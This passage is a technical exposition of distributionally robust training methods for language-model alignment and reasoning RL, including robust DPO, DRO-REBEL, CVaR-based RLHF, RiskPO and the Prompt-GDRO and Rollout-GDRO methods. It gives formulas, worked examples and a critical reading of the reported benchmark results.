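$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{good}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{good}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x)}\right)$$

The loss is high when training has raised the probability of the rejected response relative to that of the preferred one.

### When the high loss comes from a wrong label

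In the example, a loss of 1.2 means that the reward model gives the recorded preference a probability of 30%. The pair may be difficult, or the annotator may have clicked on the wrong response. The algorithm uses only the loss, so it doubles the pair's weight in either case. If the label is wrong, the extra weight pushes the model harder towards the worse response.

The problem grows as the model improves, because flipped labels stand out more. Once the model is 95% sure of the correct preference, a flipped label has a loss of 3.0. Total variation sets are especially sensitive to these outliers because all the weight that moves goes to the pair with the highest loss. In a batch of 128 pairs with $\rho = 0.2$, that pair gets about 21% of the weight, or 27 times its usual share. CVaR with $\alpha = 0.2$ would give it at most five times its usual share.

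Mandal and colleagues treat corrupted labels as a separate problem and cite other methods for it, including a version of DPO that assumes labels are flipped with a certain probability. With verifiable rewards, a wrong reference answer has a similar effect to a flipped label.

### Results outside the training distribution

For their main experiments, Mandal and colleagues trained reward models based on Google's Gemma-2B-it on 400,000 examples from Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference data. They tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a model prefers the better of two responses. Accuracies in percent, with standard errors from five runs, were:

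| Radius | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.5 ± 0.2 | 45.0 ± 0.4 | 81.0 ± 0.2 | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 72.3 ± 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 96.6 ± 0.1 | 44.3 ± 0.4 | 80.8 ± 0.2 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 72.7 ± 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 97.1 ± 0.3 | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 80.9 ± 0.3 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 87.2 ± 2.6 | 33.5 ± 3.7 | 71.2 ± 2.8 | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 61.0 ± 4.0 |
| 1.0 | 60.6 ± 12.2 | 32.3 ± 7.5 | 48.2 ± 9.2 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 46.4 ± 8.7 |

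With a radius of 0.2, accuracy on reasoning, one unfamiliar kind of data, rose by 4.6 points, but accuracy on hard chat, the weakest category, fell by 2.5 points. The average rose by only 0.6 points, which is within the noise.

In a single run with a detailed breakdown, most of the reasoning gain came from one set of mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 47.7% to 61.7%. Single-run results can be misleading here, because a radius of 0.4 gave the best overall accuracy in that same set of runs, at 74.6%, but averaged only 61.0% over five runs. The larger Mistral-7B-Instruct showed no overall gain, with 79.3% for ordinary training and 78.8% at a radius of 0.2.

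A radius of 1 allows every weighting of the batch, so each step trains on the single hardest pair. This explains the collapse at large radii, which limits how large a shift the method can prepare for. A radius of 0.2 covers a rise in a group's share from 10% to 30%, but not deployment on that group alone.

The policy results varied more. Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma with PPO on 5,000 examples and tested it on two other preference datasets. At a radius of 0.1, accuracy rose from 66.9% to 68.1% on HHH Alignment and from 59.9% to 61.6% on MT Bench, but at 0.2 both gains disappeared. When they trained Mistral with PPO, accuracy on MT Bench rose from 31.3% to 57.8% at a radius of 0.1, then fell to 28.1% at 0.6 and rose to 54.0% at 0.8. These swings look more like unstable training than an effect of robustness.

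Robust DPO did better. On Mistral, a radius of 0.4 raised accuracy from 75.5% to 80.6% on HHH Alignment and from 67.7% to 72.1% on MT Bench. Accuracy on Unified-Feedback itself also rose by two points, so part of the benefit may come from learning difficult pairs better rather than from robustness to distribution shift. Mandal and colleagues say they don't yet know why DRO helps with reasoning.

### Versions with other distances

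In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) develop DPO with KL and Wasserstein uncertainty sets. They focus mainly on changes in what people prefer, so the sets cover the preference labels as well as the prompts and responses.

The KL version gives pair $i$ a weight proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, so a smaller temperature $\tau$ concentrates more weight on the pairs with the highest losses. For the four losses in the earlier example, $\tau = 1$ gives weights of about 15%, 17%, 23% and 46%, while $\tau = 0.1$ gives the hardest pair 99.9%. Xu and colleagues' experiments use values between 0.005 and 0.1. At 0.005, a pair whose loss is 0.01 higher than another's gets more than seven times the weight.

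The Wasserstein version approximates the worst case by adding a penalty to the DPO loss:

$$\rho_0 \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_z \ell(z; \theta)\|^2}$$

The penalty is large when a small change in the data would change the loss sharply. This version therefore encourages the model to behave similarly on similar examples instead of giving difficult examples more weight.

In one test, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on synthetic preferences for text expressing mostly fear, then gradually shifted the evaluation towards anger. Ordinary DPO got worse as the preferences shifted, while both robust versions remained stable. They also trained Llama 3.2 1B on pairs of quality criteria and evaluated it on five criteria, three of which it had not trained on. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five.

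Results on general benchmarks were less uniform. With Llama 3.1 8B, KL-robust DPO at $\tau = 0.01$ scored higher than ordinary DPO on instruction following (0.75 against 0.62) and mathematics (0.22 against 0.03), but lower on MUSR, a test of multistep reasoning (0.36 against 0.44). The gain in mathematics may be partly due to a low baseline. After ordinary DPO, the 8B model scored lower in mathematics than the 1B model (0.03 against 0.08), which suggests that ordinary DPO had damaged the 8B model's mathematical ability and the robust version avoided some of the damage.

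These DPO methods train on a fixed dataset. DRO-REBEL, which Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, introduced, uses new responses from the current policy. It builds on REBEL, which samples two responses to each prompt and treats the policy update as a regression problem. The loss is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_t}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_t}(y_2 \mid x)}\right] - \big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big]\right)^2$$

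where $\pi_{\theta_t}$ is the policy at the start of the round. If the first response scores 0.6 higher and $\eta = 0.5$, the loss is zero when the odds of the first response against the second have risen by a factor of $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35. This method needs neither a critic nor PPO's clipping. DRO-REBEL minimises the worst-case version of this loss over a Wasserstein, KL or chi-squared set. Sahu and Wells report that it outperforms earlier robust and non-robust methods on the two kinds of preference shift that Xu and colleagues tested, and on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue.

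However, this loss is a poor measure of how well the policy answered. At the start of a round, both logarithms are zero, so the loss is the squared difference between the two rewards. A prompt with one good and one bad response has a high loss, while a prompt with two equally bad responses has a loss of zero. With a KL or chi-squared set, DRO-REBEL therefore initially gives extra weight to prompts with large differences in reward and the least weight to prompts on which every response fails. The GRPO loss has a similar weakness.

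### What the proofs assume

The strongest guarantees for these methods apply to models much simpler than real language models. A *linear reward* is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response. A *log-linear policy* gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of such a sum. Training a real language model changes the features as well as the weights.

Mandal and colleagues prove that training for reward estimation approaches the best possible robust loss if rewards are linear. For other reward models, they expect convergence only to a stationary point, where small parameter changes bring no first-order improvement but a much better solution may exist elsewhere. Their guarantees for policy optimisation and robust DPO assume log-linear policies.

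The policy proof also assumes that every worst-case weight stays above a positive minimum. Total variation sets usually violate this assumption, because the best-scoring prompt's weight falls to zero once the radius reaches $1/n$ for a batch of $n$ prompts. Chi-squared sets with a small radius avoid this problem, and Mandal and colleagues expect them to allow a stronger result.

Xu and colleagues also assume log-linear policies and data varied enough to determine all the policy's parameters. They prove that the error in the robust parameters shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. Halving the error bound therefore takes 16 times as much data for the robust methods and four times as much for DPO.

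Sahu and Wells prove that robust training can match the faster rate if rewards are linear, policies are log-linear and the data are similarly varied. The same technique improves the rate for Xu and colleagues' methods. Sahu and Wells also found a gap in the earlier proof, which derives a bound for one fixed setting of the parameters but applies it to parameters fitted to the same data. Closing the gap requires a bound that holds for all settings at once.

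These theorems describe how well training solves the robust problem. None of the proofs show whether the people who use the model fall within the chosen radius, which is an empirical question.

### Hard prompts and bad responses

A trainer can apply CVaR to the worst prompts or to the worst responses to each prompt, and the two can favour opposite policies. Compare two invented policies with rewards of 0 and 1:

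| Policy | Average | Worst half of prompts | Worst half of responses to each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on half the prompts, always wrong on the others | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Right half the time on every prompt | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Risk over prompts matters when a policy serves some users or topics badly, and risk over responses when an ordinary prompt occasionally produces a harmful response.

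Risk-averse RLHF, which Chaudhary and colleagues introduced in 2024, concerns responses. As Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, describe it, the method maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x, Y)\big)\big]$$

where $Y$ is a random response from the policy and $G$ is its reward minus the KL penalty. Because $G$ is a reward, CVaR here is the mean of its lowest values. The objective still averages over prompts, so good results on easy prompts can offset bad ones on hard prompts.

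A policy trained this way has a fixed level of caution. Liu and colleagues' risk-conditioned RLHF trains one policy that takes $\alpha$ as an additional input, so a user can ask for more caution in medical advice than in creative writing. It relies on another formula for CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_\eta \left\{ \eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - Z, 0)\big] \right\}$$

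The best $\eta$ is the threshold below which the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes fall. A small network learns to predict this threshold for each prompt and risk level. At the same time, the policy learns to avoid responses below it.

The main experiments use Pythia-70M, a very small model. On a safety task, Liu and colleagues scored policies by the worst fifth of their responses, with higher scores meaning less harm. A policy trained for $\alpha = 0.9$ scored 5.57 and one trained for $\alpha = 0.1$ scored 8.48. The adjustable policy was not trained at $\alpha = 0.2$ but scored 8.54, almost the same as the 8.58 of a policy trained specifically for that level. It needed about 1% more parameters and 8% more training time than a fixed policy.

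*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) mainly targets hard prompts. It combines prompts into bundles because single 0-or-1 rewards are coarse. With five prompts and eight rollouts for each, the algorithm forms eight bundles, each with one rollout per prompt. A bundle's score is its number of correct answers, from 0 to 5. The algorithm keeps running estimates of the 20th and 80th percentiles of these scores. It gives extra weight to improvements below the lower percentile and no weight to improvements above the upper one.

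Suppose the percentiles are 1 and 4 and the extra weight doubles the value of improvements in the lower tail. The advantages for scores from 0 to 5 are then −5, −3, −2, −1, 0 and 0. The first correct answer raises the advantage by 2, the second, third and fourth raise it by 1 each, and the fifth adds nothing. Every rollout in a bundle receives the bundle's advantage.

With bundles, eight failed rollouts for one prompt can still receive non-zero advantages. This helps if the policy sometimes solves the prompt, because it makes the failed responses less likely. If the policy never solves it, the bundle's score doesn't depend on which wrong answer the policy gave, so the average update for that prompt is zero, apart from the effects of clipping, and the individual updates only add noise.

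Ren and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on the mathematics problems from *DAPO*. Average accuracy on six difficult mathematics benchmarks was 40.4% with GRPO, 43.9% with DAPO and 46.7% with RiskPO. RiskPO's largest gain over DAPO was 6.7 points on AIME 2024, but that is only two of its 30 problems. On the easier GSM8K, RiskPO and DAPO tied at 80.3%.

The training curves are better evidence that the method shifts effort as intended. RiskPO and GRPO earned almost the same average reward in training, but RiskPO earned more in the lower tail and its responses remained more varied. Bundling contributed to the gain. In a separate experiment on easier mathematics, average accuracy was 65.8% without bundles, 68.3% with bundles of five and 66.7% with bundles of ten. In a large bundle, a correct answer has little influence on the advantage it receives.

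### Finding hard prompts before generating rollouts

Policy-training methods that reweight prompts, such as robust PPO and RiskPO, can identify hard prompts only after generating responses to them. *Model predictive task sampling* avoids some of this generation by training a small model to predict difficulty from earlier results. The trainer draws a pool of candidate prompts larger than the batch, predicts the policy's success on each, and generates responses only for the prompts whose predicted success is closest to a target.

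In robust control, where a simulated robot may face many different conditions, the method chooses tasks near the highest predicted risk. For language models, it usually chooses prompts with a predicted success rate near 50%. The hardest prompts are often zero-gradient prompts, so the method avoids them as well as the easiest ones.

Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, point out that the usual predictors learn how difficult tasks were for the previous policy, but the trainer uses their predictions to choose tasks for the updated one. An update can change which of two tasks is harder, and more data about the old policy won't correct this. Under the paper's smoothness assumptions, the extra error from this mismatch is at most proportional to the learning rate.

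The predictor takes the latest batch of tasks and results as context and estimates how difficult each candidate task will be after the update. It learns from recent pairs of consecutive batches, giving less weight to older pairs, and needs no additional rollouts.

Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 20,000 Countdown puzzles. On the harder of two test sets, accuracy was 51.1% with uniform sampling, 53.8% with the best earlier selection method and 55.7% with the new predictor. On the other test set, the corresponding figures were 73.8%, 73.9% and 75.1%. The new predictor also ranked prompts by difficulty more accurately throughout training. In the robust control experiments, where the method does choose near-worst tasks, it achieved higher returns on the worst tenth of tasks than every other method in four of five environments. In one walking task, the method took about 8%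 longer than ordinary training.

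## Grouping prompts by current success rate: Prompt-GDRO and Rollout-GDRO

A trainer can also group prompts by how often the policy has recently solved them. Panaganti and colleagues sort prompts into ten such bins, then use two group DRO (GDRO) methods to shift training effort between them. Prompt-GDRO gives some bins larger updates, while Rollout-GDRO gives some bins more rollouts. Both need verifiable rewards but no topic or difficulty labels.

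### Sorting prompts while the policy changes

The bins divide the pass@k scale at every 0.1 from 0.1 to 0.9. Panaganti and colleagues describe them as intervals of pass@8, which can be much higher than the success rate on a single attempt. A policy that solves a prompt 10% of the time has a pass@8 of 57%, and one that solves it 25% of the time has a pass@8 of 90%. On this scale the bottom bin holds prompts with success rates below about 1.3%, the top bin holds those above about 25%, and prompts in the middle bins are still hard.

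The training runs normally draw four rollouts per prompt, so the success rate from one visit can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. This is too coarse for ten bins, and a finer estimate has to combine several visits. With about 14,100 training prompts and 256 in each batch, each prompt comes up roughly once every 55 steps, so an estimate from three visits includes rollouts from about 110 steps earlier. If the policy has improved in the meantime, the estimate puts the prompt in too low a bin.

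Noise could also make a prompt switch back and forth between two bins. To prevent this, the classifier moves a prompt only when its estimate crosses the boundary by more than a set margin. If the margin is 0.03 and a prompt sits just below the boundary at 0.5, an estimate of 0.51 leaves it where it is, but an estimate of 0.54 moves it up. Its estimate then has to fall below 0.47 for it to move back down. A wider margin makes bin assignments more stable but delays moves that reflect real progress.

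Panaganti and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates can be very noisy early in training, and that a prompt's weight jumps when it changes bins. In preliminary tests, performance often peaked at about six bins, but they don't consider this a firm result and used ten in the main experiments.

Prompt-GDRO keeps all the prompts and uses these estimates to change how much each one counts. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead discards the prompts with the lowest and highest success rates, for example by keeping only those between 25% and 75%, on the grounds that the variance of a prompt's rewards approximates how much the policy can learn from it.

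### How Prompt-GDRO weights the bins

At each step, the algorithm computes the mean loss $\hat L_t(b)$ of the prompts in bin $b$ and blends it into a running score:

$$S_t(b) = (1-\beta)\,S_{t-1}(b) + \beta\,\hat L_t(b)$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1, one unlucky batch moves the score a tenth of the way toward that batch's value, so a bin has to stay hard for a while before its score gets high.

The score uses the mean because a sum would favour common bins. Suppose one bin has 200 prompts with a loss of 0.2 each and another has 10 prompts with a loss of 0.9 each. The totals are 40 and 9, so the easier bin would score higher because it has more prompts.

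The algorithm turns the scores into weights and multiplies the advantages by them:

$$\omega_t(b) = \exp\big(\eta\,\mathrm{clip}(S_t(b), -C, C)\big), \qquad A_i \leftarrow A_i \cdot \min\big(\omega_t(b),\, \omega_{\max}\big)$$

The constant $\eta$ sets how sharply the weights respond to the scores, and $\omega_{\max}$ caps the weights to keep a single bin from destabilising training. Panaganti and colleagues use $\eta = 0.65$ and a cap of 15. With this $\eta$, a bin whose score is one point higher than another's gets 1.9 times the weight. The method applies the same weight to every rollout for a prompt, so the policy moves further in the direction it would have gone anyway. Prompts appear in batches as often as before, and the method needs no extra rollouts.

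The weights can do little for the bottom bin, though, because most of its prompts produce no gradient. Even at the bin's upper edge, where the success rate is 1.3%, four rollouts give mixed results only about 5% of the time.

Panaganti and colleagues describe the scaling as equivalent, on average, to training on the worst-case mixture of bins, but this holds only if the bins are equally common. Suppose 95% of the prompts are in a bin with weight 1 and 5% are in a bin with weight 2. Drawing bins in proportion to their weights would give the rare bin two thirds of the training. Scaling the advantages gives it $0.05 \times 2 = 0.10$ against 0.95 for the common bin, or just under 10% of the total weight. In practice, Prompt-GDRO therefore stays much closer to the original mix of data than the group DRO objective does, unless the scores of rare bins are very high.

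### The soft worst group

The exponential weights have a neat mathematical justification. For fixed losses $L_b$, the strict worst-group objective puts all the weight on the bin with the highest loss. We can soften it by adding a bonus for spreading the weight, measured by the entropy $H(q) = -\sum_b q_b \log q_b$:

$$R_\eta(\theta) = \max_{q \in \Delta} \Big[ \tfrac{1}{\eta} H(q) + \sum_b q_b L_b(\theta) \Big]$$

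Because the weights have to add up to one, at the maximum the derivative with respect to every $q_b$ must equal the same constant $\lambda$:

$$L_b - \frac{1}{\eta}(\log q_b + 1) = \lambda$$

So $\log q_b$ equals $\eta L_b$ plus a constant, and the best weights are

$$q_b = \frac{e^{\eta L_b}}{\sum_j e^{\eta L_j}}$$

Substituting them back into the objective cancels the loss terms and leaves the *log-sum-exp* function:

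$$R_\eta(\theta) = \frac{1}{\eta} \log \sum_{b=1}^{B} e^{\eta L_b(\theta)}$$

The gradient of this function is the average of the bins' gradients, weighted by $q_b$, so a gradient descent step on the weighted mixture is also a gradient descent step on a smooth version of the worst-group loss.

The sum inside the logarithm is at least as large as its largest term and at most $B$ times as large. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\eta$ gives

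$$\max_b L_b \;\le\; R_\eta \;\le\; \max_b L_b + \frac{\log B}{\eta}$$

With a large $\eta$, the soft objective is almost the same as the strict one. But with ten bins and $\eta = 0.65$, the bound allows a gap of 3.54 between them. The rewards in these experiments are −1 for a wrong answer and +1 for a right one, so a loss defined as the negative of the average reward has a range of only 2, and the bound is not useful at this setting.

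With this setting and ten bins whose losses rise in equal steps from −0.9 to 0.9, the worst bin gets 17% of the weight, compared with 10% under equal weighting. The weighted average loss is 0.21, much nearer to the plain average of 0 than to the worst bin's 0.9. If the scores are on this scale, Prompt-GDRO favours high-loss bins only mildly, far less than worst-group training would, and the cap of 15 is never reached.

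### Why the weights and the policy should settle down

Policy updates and weight updates work against each other, so it isn't obvious that alternating between them converges. The standard argument uses *regret*, which is how much worse a sequence of choices did than the best single choice in hindsight. If the average regret per step goes to zero for both kinds of update, the worst-group loss of the time-averaged parameters approaches its lowest possible value. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, works in this setting and treats group DRO as a convex–concave problem, in which the loss surface has no separate valleys for training to get stuck in.

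Panaganti and colleagues prove a version for bins. After $T$ steps, the worst-bin loss of the averaged parameters exceeds the best achievable value by at most

$$\frac{D^2}{2\eta_\theta T} + \frac{\eta_\theta G^2}{2} + \frac{\log B}{\eta_q T} + \frac{\eta_q M^2}{8}$$

on average. Here $\eta_\theta$ and $\eta_q$ are the step sizes for the policy and the weights, $D$ is the width of the allowed parameter region, $G$ limits the size of the noisy gradients, and $M$ is the largest possible loss. Longer training shrinks the first and third terms but not the second and fourth, so a good guarantee requires smaller step sizes for longer runs. With $\eta_q = 0.65$ and losses between 0 and 2, the last term is 0.325 however long the training lasts.

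Panaganti and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is only a guide for language models, calling it an "idealized online-learning lens". The proof assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. It also assumes fixed groups, while these bins change membership throughout the run. Finally, its result applies to the average of the parameters over the whole run, whereas trainers use the parameters from one checkpoint.

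Prompt-GDRO also computes its weights differently from the rule in the proof. That rule adds up each bin's losses over all past steps, while Prompt-GDRO uses a moving average, which discounts older losses. Suppose one bin's loss stays 0.1 above another's for 100 steps, with $\eta = 0.65$. The worse bin ends up with about 665 times the weight of the other under the rule in the proof, but only 1.07 times under Prompt-GDRO. The theorem therefore doesn't cover Prompt-GDRO, although discounting older losses is a sensible defence against the collapse onto one task that occurred in the early version of Multi-Task GRPO.

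### What the score measures

Panaganti and colleagues define the loss in their analysis as the GRPO loss, which doesn't measure how hard a bin is. This undermines our assumption so far that a high loss means a hard bin. The reward part of the GRPO loss is zero in the first update on a batch whatever the success rate, which is why Multi-Task GRPO ranks tasks by mean reward instead. The rest is the KL term, which has a coefficient of 0.001 and doesn't measure difficulty either. In later updates on the same batch, the reward part is no longer zero, but it then reflects how far those updates have moved the policy.

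Group DRO has a similar problem in speech recognition. The loss that *CTC-DRO* addresses grows with the length of the recording and varies with the language's sounds, so differences in loss between languages don't match differences in recognition quality. *CTC-DRO* smooths the weight updates, among other changes, to avoid overemphasising some groups.

A footnote in the appendix allows the negative of a bin's expected reward as an optional loss, which would measure difficulty properly. But the list of experimental settings gives only the normalisation by bin share, not the loss. The plain-language summary of the later conference version, *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven RL for LLM Reasoning*, describes the difficulty signal as how often the model has recently succeeded. That signal forms the bins, but the summary doesn't specify whether it also sets the weights.

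The reported behaviour of the weights doesn't fit the negative-reward version very well. Under that version, the bottom bin would always have the largest weight, because the bins are ordered by success and it would have the lowest average reward. Panaganti and colleagues report that the heaviest weights form a band, which they call the learnable frontier, that moves up through the bins as the policy improves. Following this frontier may well be better for training than continuing to give the most weight to prompts the policy never solves, but a method that does so is closer to a curriculum such as SEC than to a worst-group method.

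The moving band is better evidence that the method adapts than another of the diagnostics, the average bin number under the weights minus the average bin number of the prompts. This difference starts out strongly positive and shrinks during training, and for the largest model it ends slightly below zero. It would also start positive and shrink, and could turn negative, if the weights were equal and never changed, because equal weights on bins 0 to 9 always average 4.5, while the prompts start mostly in the bottom bins and move up. The pattern is therefore weak support for Panaganti and colleagues' interpretation that the weights lead and the data catch up.

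### Rollout-GDRO and the price of a rollout

Rollout-GDRO leaves the advantages alone and varies the number of rollouts. Each bin gets between 2 and 12 per prompt, and the average over the batch has to stay at 4, the number that ordinary GRPO uses in the comparison. If $\hat q_b$ is bin $b$'s share of the batch and $n_b$ its number of rollouts per prompt, the constraint is

$$\sum_b \hat q_b\, n_b = \bar n = 4$$

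For each bin, the algorithm keeps a probability for every possible number of rollouts. It picks the most probable combination that meets the budget, generates the rollouts, and updates the probabilities using the results. It gets results only for the number it chose in each bin, so it has to keep some chance of trying others.

The algorithm also puts a price $\mu$ on rollouts. It compares the options for a bin by their loss plus $\mu n$, so eight extra rollouts are worthwhile only if they reduce the loss by more than $8\mu$. After each batch the price changes according to

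$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + 0.05\,(n_{\text{realised}} - \bar n)$$

The penalty per rollout increases when the average rollout count exceeds the budget and decreases when the count drops below it. But the algorithm already selects only combinations that meet the budget exactly. If that selection works as described, the average is always 4 and the penalty stays at its starting value. The penalty would then be mainly useful for explaining the method.

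### The square-root law

Additional rollouts make the gradient estimate less noisy. If a prompt in bin $b$ has noise $v_b$ with one rollout, averaging $n_b$ rollouts reduces it to about $v_b/n_b$. The best allocation then minimises

$$\sum_b \hat q_b \frac{v_b}{n_b} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_b \hat q_b\, n_b = \bar n$$

With $\mu$ as the price of a rollout, setting the derivative for each bin to zero gives

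$$-\hat q_b \frac{v_b}{n_b^2} + \mu\, \hat q_b = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n_b = \sqrt{\frac{v_b}{\mu}}$$

The share $\hat q_b$ cancels, so a rare bin gets as many rollouts per prompt as a common one with the same noise. Choosing $\mu$ to meet the budget gives the square-root law:

$$n_b^\star = \bar n\, \frac{\sqrt{v_b}}{\sum_j \hat q_j \sqrt{v_j}}$$

Suppose three quarters of the prompts are in a bin with a variance of 1, one quarter are in a bin with a variance of 9, and the mean budget is 4. The denominator is $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 3 = 1.5$. The first bin gets $4/1.5 = 2.67$ rollouts per prompt and the second gets $12/1.5 = 8$. With four rollouts everywhere, the total noise would be $(0.75 + 2.25)/4 = 0.75$. The new allocation lowers it by 25%, to 0.5625. A uniform allocation would need 5.33 rollouts per prompt to reach the same noise level. Rollouts come in whole numbers, so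 the real algorithm would have to use something like 3 and 7, which also averages 4 and gives 0.571.

Statisticians call this result Neyman allocation, from surveys that sample different parts of a population at different rates. Applying it to GRPO takes some care because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rollout set, so changing one rollout alters the advantages of all the others. Panaganti and colleagues show that, with bounded rewards and bounded policy gradients, replacing one of $n$ rollouts changes a prompt's gradient by at most a constant divided by $n$, so the variance falls at least as fast as $1/n$.

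The constant is very large, however, because it contains $1/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the number added to the standard deviation to avoid division by zero. If $\delta$ is one millionth, that factor is a trillion. The constant is also the same for every bin, and with equal variances the law would give every bin the same number of rollouts. So the proof supports the $1/n$ pattern, but any benefit from uneven allocation depends on real differences in noise between bins, which the algorithm has to measure.

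Panaganti and colleagues describe the allocator's feedback in two ways. The main description uses the average GRPO loss, which is again zero on the first update whatever the number of rollouts. At the end of the appendix, they instead mention the variance of rewards or advantages within each bin as a practical stand-in for gradient noise. Their no-regret proof for the allocator leads to the lowest-noise allocation only if the feedback measures noise, and the proof also assumes that the policy and bin shares stay fixed.

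### Low variance is not the same as easy

If the algorithm uses reward variance, the square-root law gives the hardest prompts fewer rollouts than prompts the policy solves about half the time. With rewards of −1 and +1, the variance for a success rate of $p$ is $4p(1-p)$, which is 1 for a prompt solved half the time and about 0.04 for one solved once in a hundred attempts. The square roots are 1 and about 0.2, so the first prompt should get about five times as many rollouts as the second.

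This makes sense for reducing noise, since a prompt that nearly always fails gives nearly the same result every time. But extra rollouts on such a prompt can also find a correct answer to learn from. At $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success is 2% with two rollouts and 11% with twelve. *Reinforce-Ada* gives harder prompts more rollouts for this reason. Rollout-GDRO allocates rollouts by variance, so it would give these prompts more only once the policy starts to solve them.

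The reported allocations follow this pattern, with rollouts moving towards what Panaganti and colleagues call the transition zone. To check the effect on noise, they estimated each bin's variability from the training logs and compared Rollout-GDRO with giving every bin four rollouts. The weighted standard error was 37.1% lower for the smallest of their three models, 22.6% lower for the middle one and 33.4% lower for the largest. These reductions are large, since the cap of 12 rollouts per bin, three times the average, limits any reduction to 42%. However, the measure is based on the variability of the loss, not of the gradient.

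Panaganti and colleagues report that, at step 300, over 80% of the middle model's rollout budget went to the top five bins, which held less than 20% of the prompts. This can't be right as worded. The other prompts, more than 80% of the total, must get at least two rollouts each, which takes up at least 1.6 of the average of 4 rollouts per prompt, or 40% of the budget. The top five bins could therefore have had 60% at most. The figure makes sense if it adds up rollouts per prompt across bins and ignores how many prompts each bin contains. For example, if five bins get 12 rollouts per prompt and the other five get 2, the top five account for 60 out of 70, or 86%. The claim that some prompts get up to ten times as many rollouts as under a uniform allocation also can't be right as worded, because the limit of 12 rollouts per prompt is only three times the uniform allocation of 4.

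### Results on three model sizes

Panaganti and colleagues trained Qwen3-Base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the English part of *DAPO*'s mathematics problems, and compared each method with GRPO. They tested them on the MATH-500, AIME, AMC, Minerva and Olympiad mathematics benchmarks and on GPQA, which contains science questions. Apart from pass@8, the figures below are average success rates over eight attempts, in percent:

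| Model | Method | MATH-500 | AIME | GPQA | Mean of all six | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | GRPO | 50.6 | 5.4 | 26.4 | 25.8 | 50.7 |
| | Prompt-GDRO | 63.2 | 6.9 | 29.3 | 29.7 | 55.7 |
| | Rollout-GDRO | 64.0 | 7.5 | 27.7 | 30.0 | 56.1 |
| 4B | GRPO | 72.1 | 11.3 | 35.5 | 38.0 | 56.3 |
| | Prompt-GDRO | 75.8 | 12.9 | 40.9 | 43.6 | 63.7 |
| | Rollout-GDRO | 75.2 | 14.0 | 38.5 | 43.5 | 62.3 |
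| 8B | GRPO | 73.5 | 14.4 | 42.3 | 43.6 | 62.0 |
| | Prompt-GDRO | 76.2 | 16.0 | 43.8 | 46.9 | 67.6 |
| | Rollout-GDRO | 77.9 | 15.6 | 43.3 | 46.1 | 67.8 |

The paper's headline gains of 10.6% for Prompt-GDRO and 10.1% for Rollout-GDRO are relative increases in pass@8, averaged over the three model sizes. In percentage points they are about 6.0 and 5.7. Both methods beat GRPO on every benchmark at every size (36 comparisons), including the science questions that were far from the training data. This consistency is more persuasive than any single gain, since some gains are tiny. Prompt-GDRO gains only 0.05 points on Minerva at 1.7B, and the 1.5-point gain on AIME at that size amounts to seven more correct answers in 480 attempts.

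All of these results come from the peak checkpoint of each run. Accuracy fluctuates between checkpoints, so picking the best one inflates the score. If a run had 20 equally good checkpoints whose measured accuracies had independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the best would look nearly two points too good on average. GRPO's scores are inflated too, so the comparison is unfair only if one method's accuracy fluctuates more or it has more checkpoints to choose from. Still, final checkpoints should be expected to score lower, and there are no repeated runs to show how much chance contributed.

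The choice of baseline matters more. With Prompt-GDRO, the 4B model matched the 8B model trained with GRPO on the six-benchmark mean. This may be because Prompt-GDRO works well, or because plain GRPO with four rollouts is a weak baseline, since many of those rollouts produce no gradient. In Ramesh and colleagues' experiments, a sampler that filled the batch with useful prompts produced most of the gain. Panaganti and colleagues don't include DAPO's dynamic sampling in this comparison, so it's unclear how much their bins would add to it. They also acknowledge that they haven't tested all parts of their methods separately.

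The methods are designed to use few extra rollouts, but their bookkeeping takes time. For the 4B model, it increased the time needed to compute advantages from 0.04 seconds per step to 0.36 with Prompt-GDRO and 0.45 with Rollout-GDRO. Panaganti and colleagues note that this contributes to slowing the whole run. The same number of rollouts can also take different amounts of computation, since responses to prompts in some bins may be longer.

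The experiments run Prompt-GDRO and Rollout-GDRO separately, and combining them is left for future work. Combining them would take more than switching both on. Doubling a bin's advantages quadruples its gradient variance, so under the square-root law that bin should get twice as many rollouts relative to the others. An allocator that uses only reward variance would not account for this.

### The comparison with known classes on MATH

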